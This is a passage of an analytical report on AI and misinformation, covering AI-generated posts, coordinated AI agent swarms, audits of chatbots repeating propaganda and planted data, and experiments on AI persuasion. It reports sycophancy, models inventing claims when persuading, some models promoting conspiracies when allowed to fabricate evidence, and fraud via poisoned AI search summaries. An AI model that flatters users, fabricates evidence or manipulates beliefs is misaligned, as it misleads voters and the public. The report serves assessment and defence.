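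This is the best evidence that counting posts can understate AI's reach. But the AI posts in both studies were unusual in ways that make their popularity less alarming. Drolsbach and colleagues found that they were more often about entertainment and less often negative. In the later study, the AI posts attracted mostly likes, while falsely captioned posts prompted relatively more replies and reposts. Many of the people who liked the AI posts may have enjoyed a funny picture without believing it.

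### Belief and action

People can mistake an AI-generated video for real footage and still reject what the speaker says, or recognise it as synthetic and still accept the accusation it makes. Yet their inability to recognise AI content is often presented as evidence that they believe it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Most still failed to identify the videos, but that does not show that they believed what the videos said.

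In a study by Drolsbach and colleagues, a language model that already knew the posts were misleading rated AI-generated misinformation as less believable and less harmful than other misinformation. Human coders largely agreed with the model when they compared pairs of posts, but they too were judging how other people would react to a post. The researchers did not survey people who had seen the posts on X.

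Experiments can measure belief directly by asking people before and after they read something. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,293 registered US voters by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Those who read a false article about election fraud or a similar rumour became more confident in the rumour, by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers adapted the articles from real ones on Breitbart, so the result is a useful estimate of how much conventional misinformation can change belief when people read it in full, though many people on social media would scroll past it.

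There is much less evidence about whether people act on false content. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact judged that 46 of them (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, including unrest, scams and damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential.

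These are judgments about what an item could do, based on a model of harm, not observations of what people did. Fact-checkers also tend to look for false content that seems important, and Full Fact acknowledges that the collection isn't exhaustive. The sample therefore doesn't show that 41% of AI-generated misinformation in Britain is dangerous. It is more useful as a list of ways such content could cause harm, which others can then measure.

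### Does supply matter?

In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that demand and distribution, rather than supply, limit misinformation. The internet already contains far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people rarely look for them. If attention is the scarce resource, new false articles will mostly compete with old ones.

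Much of the evidence since then fits this account. False captions are still more common than AI fakes, although good image generators have been available for years. There is also a lack of evidence that people widely shared AI-made influence content. In the midterms, campaigns still had to pay to show their AI ads to voters.

The argument is weaker if producing more content helps some of it find an audience. Suppose each post has a one in 10,000 chance of going viral. A propagandist who makes 100 posts has about a 1% chance that at least one goes viral, while one who makes 10,000 has a 63% chance. This assumes that the odds don't fall as everyone else posts more. If the odds do fall, one propagandist may gain at another's expense while the public sees no more falsehoods. The higher virality of AI images is some evidence that new content can win attention, but it doesn't establish that people's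 total exposure to falsehoods has risen.

A more serious challenge comes from AI that could spread content as well as produce it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms", groups of cooperating AI agents that mimic human social behaviour. A swarm could run thousands of personas that build up histories, reply to one another and adjust to what works. It could also supply its own reactions to posts, and Drolsbach and colleagues cite research showing that posts with many visible reactions seem more credible whether or not they are accurate.

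People who defend Taiwan against propaganda told Daepp and colleagues that they saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common certain narratives appear online. A swarm could do this without making false statements, by making a fringe opinion look popular. Studies that count posts with fact-checking notes would miss such a campaign.

Field evidence from 2026 shows that AI is being used for propaganda, but not yet that an AI swarm has changed public opinion. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and videos that exaggerated their country's military strength during its conflict with the United States and Israel. This was a large increase in supply, but it doesn't show how many people believed the content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms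 a plausible near-future escalation and describes their full capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched". Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the ultimate impact is "not predetermined".

### An observation that would decide between them

The two accounts lead to different predictions about how much false content people see. If demand and distribution limit that exposure, false claims should make up about the same share of what people view even after a large increase in AI content. If swarms can overcome that limit, the share should rise in the communities they enter and fall when a platform removes the swarms.

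Suppose investigators find out when a network entered 50 online groups and identify 50 similar groups that it did not enter. False claims rise from 2% to 3.5% of what human members view in the targeted groups, and from 2% to 2.5% in the others, perhaps because an election is approaching. The rise is one percentage point larger in the targeted groups, which is an estimate of what the network added. A result close to zero across many such networks would strongly support Simon, Altay and Mercier. Surveys of members in both sets of groups could show whether beliefs had also changed.

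The test requires a random sample of what members saw, since a sample of flagged posts would miss anything the network did unnoticed. It also requires platforms to separate human viewers from bots, or the swarm's own accounts would inflate the audience count. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* recommends that researchers develop observable indicators of persistence, coordination, adaptation and the division of tasks. Without these indicators, a swarm is hard to tell apart from a few hundred enthusiastic supporters.

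Until someone runs such a test, the demand-side account is the better supported of the two for ordinary public posts. There is much less evidence that it holds for coordinated personas, because the available counts were not designed to find them.

### AI against falsehoods

The net effect also depends on how AI affects fact-checking. Contributors to Community Notes already use AI to check posts, and often link to answers from Grok, the chatbot built into X, as evidence. This could speed up checking, but it can also introduce errors. In the test by Chrysidis and colleagues, a version of Grok identified 52% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 21% of the real ones.

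Notes also tend to appear late. The first note on an AI-generated video typically took 11.3 hours to appear, about two hours longer than on a real video with a false caption. In X's own early tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts, but a study after the wider launch found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because the notes appeared too late.

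"Pre-bunking" avoids the delay by warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. In the experiment by Washington University and Caltech, some voters read a short AI-generated warning before the false article, and others read a neutral article about remote work and urban planning. Confidence in the rumour fell slightly among those who had read the warning, but rose by 0.43 points among the others. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Once experts had refined the instructions to the model, its articles worked as well without further human review as with it.

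The experiment ensured that people read the warning first, which no election authority can do. Demand and distribution limit how many people see corrections, as they do for falsehoods, and voters who distrust officials may avoid the warning. If the warning fully protected everyone who read it, but only a tenth of those who later read the false article had read it, the average rise in confidence would drop from 0.43 points to 0.39. An AI tool that wrote ten times as many warnings would not reduce the rise further unless more people read them.

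## Checking what chatbots tell the people who ask them

A chatbot's false answer goes straight to someone who asked the question and may be about to act on the reply. Demand and distribution limit the spread of false posts, which have to find an audience, but this is less reassuring for chatbots. Because the answers are private, researchers audit chatbots by asking them questions and grading the replies.

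### How a false answer arises

A language model produces text that is likely to follow the question, and when it lacks the facts it may invent something plausible, such as a court case that never took place. Many assistants now search the web first and cite the pages they used, but the citations don't always support the answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that about one in nine factual claims in the AI summaries above Google's search results had no support in the cited pages. Petrova (2026) reports this finding in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, along with the threat to publishers' income. An unsupported claim may still be true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), only a small fraction of the unsupported cases contained fabrications, and the rest lacked citations.

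Searching the web also exposes an assistant to weak or planted sources. The risk is greatest in a "data void", a topic with few reliable pages, and some people fill these voids on purpose. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, put 57 questions to ten chatbots about stories created by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories 32% of the time, often citing Dougan's fake local news sites. Criminals can also plant information to commit fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used planted information in Google's summaries to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

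Other answers are out of date because the model's training ended before the information changed, or because its search tool relied on an old copy of a page. A voter can get the address of last year's polling place, for example. Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about that content.

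Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to agree with the user's opinion. It arises partly because developers train assistants on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. An auditor can measure sycophancy by asking the same question with and without an opinion attached. If a chatbot calls a safe vaccine dangerous in 2% of neutral conversations, but in 12% of those where the user says she distrusts vaccines, sycophancy adds 10 percentage points to the error rate. An average over all users would hide this difference. Because the errors go mainly to people who are already inclined to believe them, sycophancy may do more to reinforce false beliefs than to create them.

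### How an audit works

The choice of questions largely determines the result. A representative sample would come from users' real questions, but AI companies hold those records, so outside auditors write their own. NewsGuard bases its questions on false claims spreading online. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes NewsGuard's three styles of question: neutral, leading (which assumes the claim is true) and malicious (from a user who wants help spreading it).

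A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so auditors should ask it several times. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Russian disinformation, with four runs of each question in each of two countries, for a total of 416 answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their position on the false claim in 3–4% of cases when a question was repeated, but Gemini did so in 17%. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while twenty runs have a 12% chance. More runs don't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

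Graders then have to decide what counts as a serious error. NPR, the American public radio network, used rules that other auditors could apply. Its graders checked whether an answer opened with a direct, accurate response, accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a complete failure, and any other was "muddled". Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and added only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. A user who read to the end might not have been misled, but many people would have stopped earlier.

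### What the audits found

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a large audit of chatbots' answers about the news, which Çıtak (2026) describes in *EBU and BBC study finds AI assistants often misreport news*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. The 20% figure is the better starting point for estimating how many people end up with false beliefs, since a true answer with a bad citation doesn't mislead anyone about the news. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, so it would be useful to have independent graders as well.

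NewsGuard's results vary a good deal from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% |
| June 2025 | 40% for both together | |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | not stated |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's explanation for the increase, which is that the chatbots had stopped refusing questions. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across all questions. The share of all questions that got neither a false answer nor a refusal also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that web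 access, like the greater willingness to answer, made chatbots more useful for some questions but also amplified misinformation.

The rate can also change with the claims tested. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a combined share of false answers and non-responses of 25% in July, down from 40% in June. Chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. The subjects of the June claims included the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, and NewsGuard (2025) attributed many errors to fast-moving news, where falsehoods spread before accurate reports appear.

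The latest overall rate NewsGuard has publicly announced comes from the January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims. With so few claims, one that every chatbot gets wrong can add ten percentage points to the result. NewsGuard ran the test again in May with the same numbers of chatbots and claims, but its announcement leaves out the overall rate. Rankings of individual chatbots are even less reliable. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives August 2025 error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini. If each chatbot answered 30 questions, they differed by two answers.

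Adversarial questions make these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 20% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malicious ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would report 28%, although a curious user would see the false claim in only 5% of answers, and only when asking about a claim of this kind. Malicious users aren't misled, because they wanted the falsehood, so their results belong in an estimate of how much false content people can make rather than how many people chatbots deceive.

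Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of their 416 answers supported a false claim, even though five of their 13 questions came from a NewsGuard report that gave a rate of 33%. They criticise that report for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, chatbots cited a Kremlin-linked network of sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. They conclude that data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage, explain these citations better than "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with falsehoods for models to absorb. The two explanations overlap, because propagandists can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered. The test was also limited to English and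 to a single day in April 2025.

Tests in English may understate how often chatbots fail. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting both false answers and non-responses.

Some alarming error rates come from tests of a different task. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which eight AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of 1,600 queries. The tools had to identify a news article and credit its source. Errors on this task matter to publishers, but the error rate is a poor guide to how often a chatbot misinforms someone who asks about an election.

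### Compared with a web search

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared AI tools with ordinary search engines, using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each story. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

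For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search results, but the AI summaries on search pages failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

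The rule was lenient on the search engines, because one good link was enough even if few users would have clicked on it. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to apply the failure rates to all searches, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between chatbots and search engines, since both were given the same questions. With only 15 stories, though, a different selection could change the ranking.

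Assistants therefore seem to do fairly well on falsehoods that reliable sources have already examined. NewsGuard had written fact checks on all 15 stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who studies digital persuasion, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This is usually the case in the first hours after a new accusation.

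### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In it, a man using the name of one of Talarico's former students falsely accused Talarico of committing sexual assault in 2012, when he was a schoolteacher.

The next day, the real former student told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detector rated the post's two clips more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, and the lip movements did not fully match the sound. Detectors often err, so the student's denial is the stronger evidence that the video was fake.

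*Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (Ravitch, 2026) reprints a PolitiFact article that traced the video to an account created in September, with Romania as the sign-up country. Darren Linvill, who heads Clemson University's Media Forensic Hub, attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda campaign. The same group used a paid actor in 2024 to make a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, so AI saved it some work on a kind of attack it had already used.

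Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that NewsGuard found chatbots repeating the false claim almost 24 hours after the video appeared. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both did so when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview also repeated the claim, citing sources that didn't mention the matter. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, since the video did accuse him, but a useful answer would have added that the accusation was unverified. Lead Stories searched two news services that day and found no report of the accusation from an established outlet, and an assistant could have told users the same. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

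Published figures for the video's reach differ. In *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, an article in a partisan newsletter, Shalev (2026) reports that fifteen bots shared it at once, an account with 185,000 followers picked it up, and it had more than 500,000 views by the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations says more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Koithan (2026), in *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*, cites the New York Times for close to a million views of the group's deepfakes. These figures probably count views rather than people, and they don't show how many viewers could vote in Texas.

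There is no public count of how many people asked a chatbot about the accusation, how many got a false answer or how many believed it. The Council's article argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but gives no figures. Many of those who asked had presumably heard the rumour already, in which case the chatbots confirmed it more than they spread it. Confirming it is still a serious failure, because it misleads voters who were trying to check whether the rumour was true. The article acknowledges that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

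### From an error rate to people misled

An assessor who has an error rate still needs to know how many questions people ask and what they do with the answers. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the method:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| News questions in a week | 5 million (1 million users ask five each) |
| Answers with a serious error | 5% |
| Users who check an answer | 20%, and they always find the error |
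| Users who believe a false answer they haven't checked | 50% |

The chatbot gives 250,000 seriously wrong answers. Users don't check 200,000 of them, and they believe 100,000 of those. If errors occur at random, each answer has a 2% chance of misleading the person who asked. About 96,000 people are then misled at least once, rather than 100,000, because a few are misled more than once.

The number of wrong answers users believe depends heavily on the error rate. If that rate were 20%, the share of answers with major inaccuracies in the European study, users would believe 400,000 wrong answers instead of the original 100,000. Doubling the share of users who check, from 20% to 40%, would reduce the original figure only to 75,000.

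The baseline can determine whether a chatbot increases or reduces the number of times people are misled. Suppose the same people would otherwise have used a search engine, which would have misled them on 1.5% of their questions, or 75,000 times. The chatbot then adds 25,000 cases in which someone is misled. If the search engine would have misled them on 2.5%, the chatbot prevents 25,000 cases. NPR's comparison suggests that the second result is a real possibility for chatbots but less likely for AI summaries.

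The calculation counts all errors equally, but their effect also depends on how they are distributed. If 100,000 false beliefs all concern one candidate in the week of an election, they could change the result, whereas many would have little effect on public life if they were spread over thousands of subjects. An audit that averages over a year could give both cases the same score, so an assessor should also test chatbots on new claims in the first hours after they appear.

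## Measuring in experiments how persuasive AI is

The chatbots in those audits mostly misled people by accident. A campaign or a government can also instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. Researchers need experiments to measure how well this works, because a transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not whether it convinced anybody.

### What a sound experiment looks like

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with a rent cap on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Researchers randomly assign half of them to a chatbot that argues for the cap and the other half to one that chats about recycling. Afterwards the first group averages 61 and the second 52. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the control group moved by 2 points without hearing any argument for the cap. Subtracting the control group's change is justified because people were assigned at random. If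 they had chosen their own chatbot, those already starting to favor the cap might have picked the one that supported it.

An average effect of nine points on this scale can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, since someone who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes the cap. Effects are easier to interpret when the outcome is yes or no. If the chatbot asks people to sign a petition, an effect of nine percentage points means nine more signatures for every 100 people.

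The experiment also needs to compare AI with human persuasion, since people already persuade one another without chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) assigned 5,198 people to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration policy, watch a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or watch an unrelated video. It found no distinguishable difference between the chatbot and the teacher, either immediately or five weeks later. The comparison is realistic, but the persuader and the medium both differ, so it can't establish how persuasive a person would have been in the same chat window.

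In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that advocated one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those typical of video advertisements, though an advertising group in the same experiment would have provided a stronger comparison. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that a conversation of about six minutes could move American preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* adds that the models had more effect on people who initially opposed the candidate. Nature Asia (2025) notes that all participants knew the AI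 would try to persuade them, which a real campaign might not disclose.

Researchers should measure people's attitudes before and after they see a message, rather than ask how persuasive it seemed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* warns that people can think more highly of a message without changing their minds. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), 14 graduate students rated petitions from before and after a platform added an AI writing tool. They found the later petitions more persuasive, but those petitions didn't achieve more. Highly rated petitions had tended to do better before the tool was added, but afterwards this link weakened or even reversed, so the ratings became a poor guide to whether a petition would succeed.

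A follow-up survey shows whether the effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) surveyed people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect remained. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month in the election experiments.

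### AI against champions and canvassers

Taken together, early studies found AI about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that difference is half a point.

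This average is of little use for judging a current chatbot. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. Two measured how effective the message seemed. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model in one test, and 52% more persuasive in another.

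*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI against skilled people. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

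| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | chose the issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
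| AI models | an instruction to provide information | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best could win £1,000. The highest estimated effect for any individual was four points below the AI average. Of the participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

These people were talking to strangers, though, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive. The software also blocked pasting, which kept AI-written replies out of the human conversations but prevented the debaters from using prepared material.

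In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same proposals again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. But an assessor who used the effect measured immediately after the conversations to estimate AI's influence on an election ten months away would overstate it almost sevenfold.

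### More claims, faster

The leading explanation for AI's advantage is that it supplies more information in less time. Much of the evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, later published in Science, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen and exchange personal experiences, were both less effective than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

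Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after that stage.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift opinion, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So restricting access to the largest models would not keep persuasive AI away from a determined group with modest resources.

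Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An automated checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to provide information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts making things up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

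The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

The link between claims and persuasion could still have another cause, so the 2026 study of expert persuaders tested the explanation directly. The elite debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues first gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters' persuasive effect rose by one point,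 which could have been chance. The researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants felt they had learned less and found its arguments weaker. They also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood, but these two ratings fell only about half as much.

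This is good evidence that speed and length give AI its lead over experts. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters. The study's figures imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on facts also did no better than those who relied on stories, shared values or listening. Debaters may choose their few claims better, or a long, quick reply may impress people for reasons other than its content.

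### Tailoring arguments to the person

Many people have worried that AI would persuade by exploiting what it knows about someone, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls the role of personalisation decisive, citing a study in which personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. If 40% of people would otherwise have moved towards the speaker's view, that increase would raise the share to about 55%.

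*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* arrived at the 81.2% figure by comparing GPT-4, which was given personal data, with human debaters, who were given none. The figure therefore reflects both the effect of tailoring and the difference between GPT-4 and a person.

Experiments that change only the tailoring have found much smaller effects. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. Personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that tailored appeals led to higher donations than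 generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies.

One possible reason for the small gains is that a chatbot can already tailor its arguments somewhat to what a person says in the conversation. If a man says he opposes a rent cap because he lets out a flat, the chatbot can respond to that reason, and adding his age may make little difference. These results don't rule out larger effects from the more intimate information that people give a companion app over several months.

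### From opinions to actions

Campaigns ultimately want people to vote, give money or sign petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of action directly. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In experiments involving 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

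The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. When the model could combine all the strategies, the effect on signing was 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. But one experiment compared only eight strategies and the other only 15 combinations of model and instruction, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. More usefully for assessors, they also found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. An AI campaign could therefore affect an election by getting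 sympathisers to vote, and a survey of opinions would hardly detect it.

AI's lead over professional persuaders was largest when the task was to raise donations. In the last of the experiments on expert persuaders, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

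The multiple is less certain than the 15p gap, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Participants were also giving away pennies they had just been given, which is a much smaller step than setting up a monthly payment.

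### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims are easier to argue for, more persuasive AI might correct more false beliefs than it creates. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) presents arguments for and against this possibility. If the advantage of arguing for the truth grows as arguments improve, deceptive AI would be much less dangerous. But a liar isn't limited to the facts and can choose whatever argument sounds best.

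In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked with a model that argued either for or against that theory. Nearly all the theories were false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects was well within what chance could produce. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results, so its safeguards made little difference. Truth did have an advantage in the largest changes in belief. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of those who heard the case against a theory, but only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

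Participants also rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial. Similarly, in their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell whether their partner's claims were accurate.

Costello and colleagues restored an advantage for arguments against conspiracies by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Sometimes the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But true statements could still mislead. For example, a model can list a government's real secret programmes and leave the reader to infer one that never existed, which checking each sentence would not catch.

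In another experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the conspiracies, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether truth has an advantage therefore depends partly on what developers train their models to do, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

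After the first experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims that participants had just heard, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This was close to an ideal correction, because it came immediately and addressed the exact claims that had misled each person. A voter who hears an invented statistic from a campaign's chatbot is unlikely to get a similar correction.

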